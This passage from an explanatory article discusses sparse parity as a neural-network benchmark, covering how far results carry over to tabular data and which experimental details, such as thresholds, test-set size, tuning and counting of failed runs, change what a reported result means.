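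They then tested dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. It reduced the number of effective features by up to half, and narrow networks were the most sensitive. Their explanation is that a feature needs copies in several neurons to survive dropout, which leaves less room for other features. Accuracy also fell as dropout increased, so part of the reduction may have come from the networks learning less of the task.

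### Does it carry over to real data?

Parity is an artificial task because real labels almost never depend on a few inputs without correlating with any of them individually. Methods that help with parity may therefore not help on other tasks.

Edelman and colleagues tested this on 16 tabular classification tasks, in which each example is a row of a table. Tables resemble sparse parity because each column has its own meaning and often only some columns matter. Wider hidden layers and mostly zero starting weights, which had helped with parity, also let networks learn more from small tabular datasets. These networks sometimes did better than carefully tuned random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees and are among the strongest methods for tables.

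Succeeding only sometimes is a modest result, but random forests are a demanding comparison. A decision tree usually splits on one column at a time, choosing whichever improves its predictions most. In a parity on uniform bits, no single column improves them at all. Trees do well on real tables, so single columns in those tables must often carry useful information, unlike in parity. Real tables still resemble parity in that the learner has to find a few relevant inputs among many.

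Rankings of training methods carry over less reliably from one task to another. On handwritten digits, exact egalitarian gradient descent reached the target accuracy in 24 seconds and Grokfast in 29. When Pasand and Dohmatob trained a small transformer on modular multiplication, Grokfast was faster, taking 114 seconds while exact egalitarian gradient descent took 180.

Among the mechanisms Leon tested, structural plasticity mattered most for sparse parity, but homeostasis mattered most on a second task. The inputs in that task were 40,000 real numbers drawn from four noisy clusters arranged like the corners of XOR, and some training labels were wrong. Parity results are therefore better evidence that a mechanism can work, or that a method can fail, than that one method is better than another in general.

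### How to judge a parity result

"Parity" in a paper's title can also refer to whether a whole number is even or odd, as in *Wavelet-Based Parity Detection Revisited* (Mutlu, 2026). The last binary digit gives the answer, so there is no hidden set of bits to find. The paper's method, which combines signal processing and clustering, was right 84% of the time, and its accuracy fell to chance when the last digit was hidden. An earlier version of the experiment had used the same labels to build the classifier and to score it, an error that can occur in any benchmark.

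When the task really is parity, several details of the experiment affect what a result means.

| Detail | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| n and k | They set the difficulty, k above all. |
| Uniform or biased inputs | Biased inputs let a network find the relevant bits one at a time. |
| Fresh or reused examples | Grokking needs reused examples. With fresh ones, success doesn't show how small a fixed dataset could be. |
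| Wrong labels | With 49% of labels wrong, detecting a correlation takes about 2,500 times as many examples. |
| Starting weights | Weights of ±1 make the parity of all the bits learnable, while Gaussian weights appear to prevent it. |
| Tuning | A method with an extra setting benefits from every value the researchers try. |
| Success threshold | One method can reach 90% accuracy first and another 100%. |
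| Failed runs and restarts | An average over successful runs can make an unreliable method look fast. |

In Leon's experiments on the noisy clusters with homeostasis switched on, networks that kept only 35% of their connections reached 90% test accuracy sooner in all 17 comparisons but reached 100% later in 16 of them. In one pair, the sparser network reached 90% at step 1,424 instead of 1,694, and 100% at step 3,012 instead of 2,503.

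Test set size also matters. Merrill and colleagues tested on 100 strings, as did Leon. A network that gets 3% of all strings wrong has about a 5% chance of a perfect score on such a test.

In Pasand and Dohmatob's sparse parity results, the ranking of two methods depends on how failures are counted. Measured in seconds, column normalisation was about 10 times as fast as plain SGD on two problems but failed on the third, at k = 4. The exact method solved all three and was 14.5, 2.5 and 5 times as fast as plain SGD, an average of 7.3. Column normalisation has the higher average speed-up, 10.1, if its failure is left out, but the lower one, 6.8, if the failure counts as a speed-up of zero.

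Pasand and Dohmatob excluded the failure from their published average and noted this beside the table. The average also includes six modular arithmetic problems, and column normalisation still beats the exact method on it even if the failure counts as zero.

Tuning can also reverse a comparison. When the rank was tuned separately for each of the three parity problems, the approximate method needed on average 80 times fewer epochs than plain SGD, and the exact method needed 36 times fewer. But the best rank was 40 for the first problem and 30 for the other two, and rank 40 failed at k = 4, so someone facing a new problem would not know which to choose. With rank 30 throughout, the best of the ranks that solved all three problems, the approximate method needed only 24 times fewer epochs on average, a smaller speedup than the exact method's.

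Success rates and times are most useful together. In *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks*, Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues (2026) train many networks from different random starting weights and report the fraction that reach essentially zero loss. They study a different task, but this measure would also suit parity.

Leon's tables, by contrast, average the time only over runs that reached the threshold. Suppose one method reaches it in 10 epochs but in only one run out of 20, while another always takes 100 epochs. By this measure, the first looks ten times as fast. The 1980s rules for parity benchmarks would have counted the failed runs too. If each of those lasts 300 epochs before a restart, the first method needs about 5,700 epochs on average to produce one working network.
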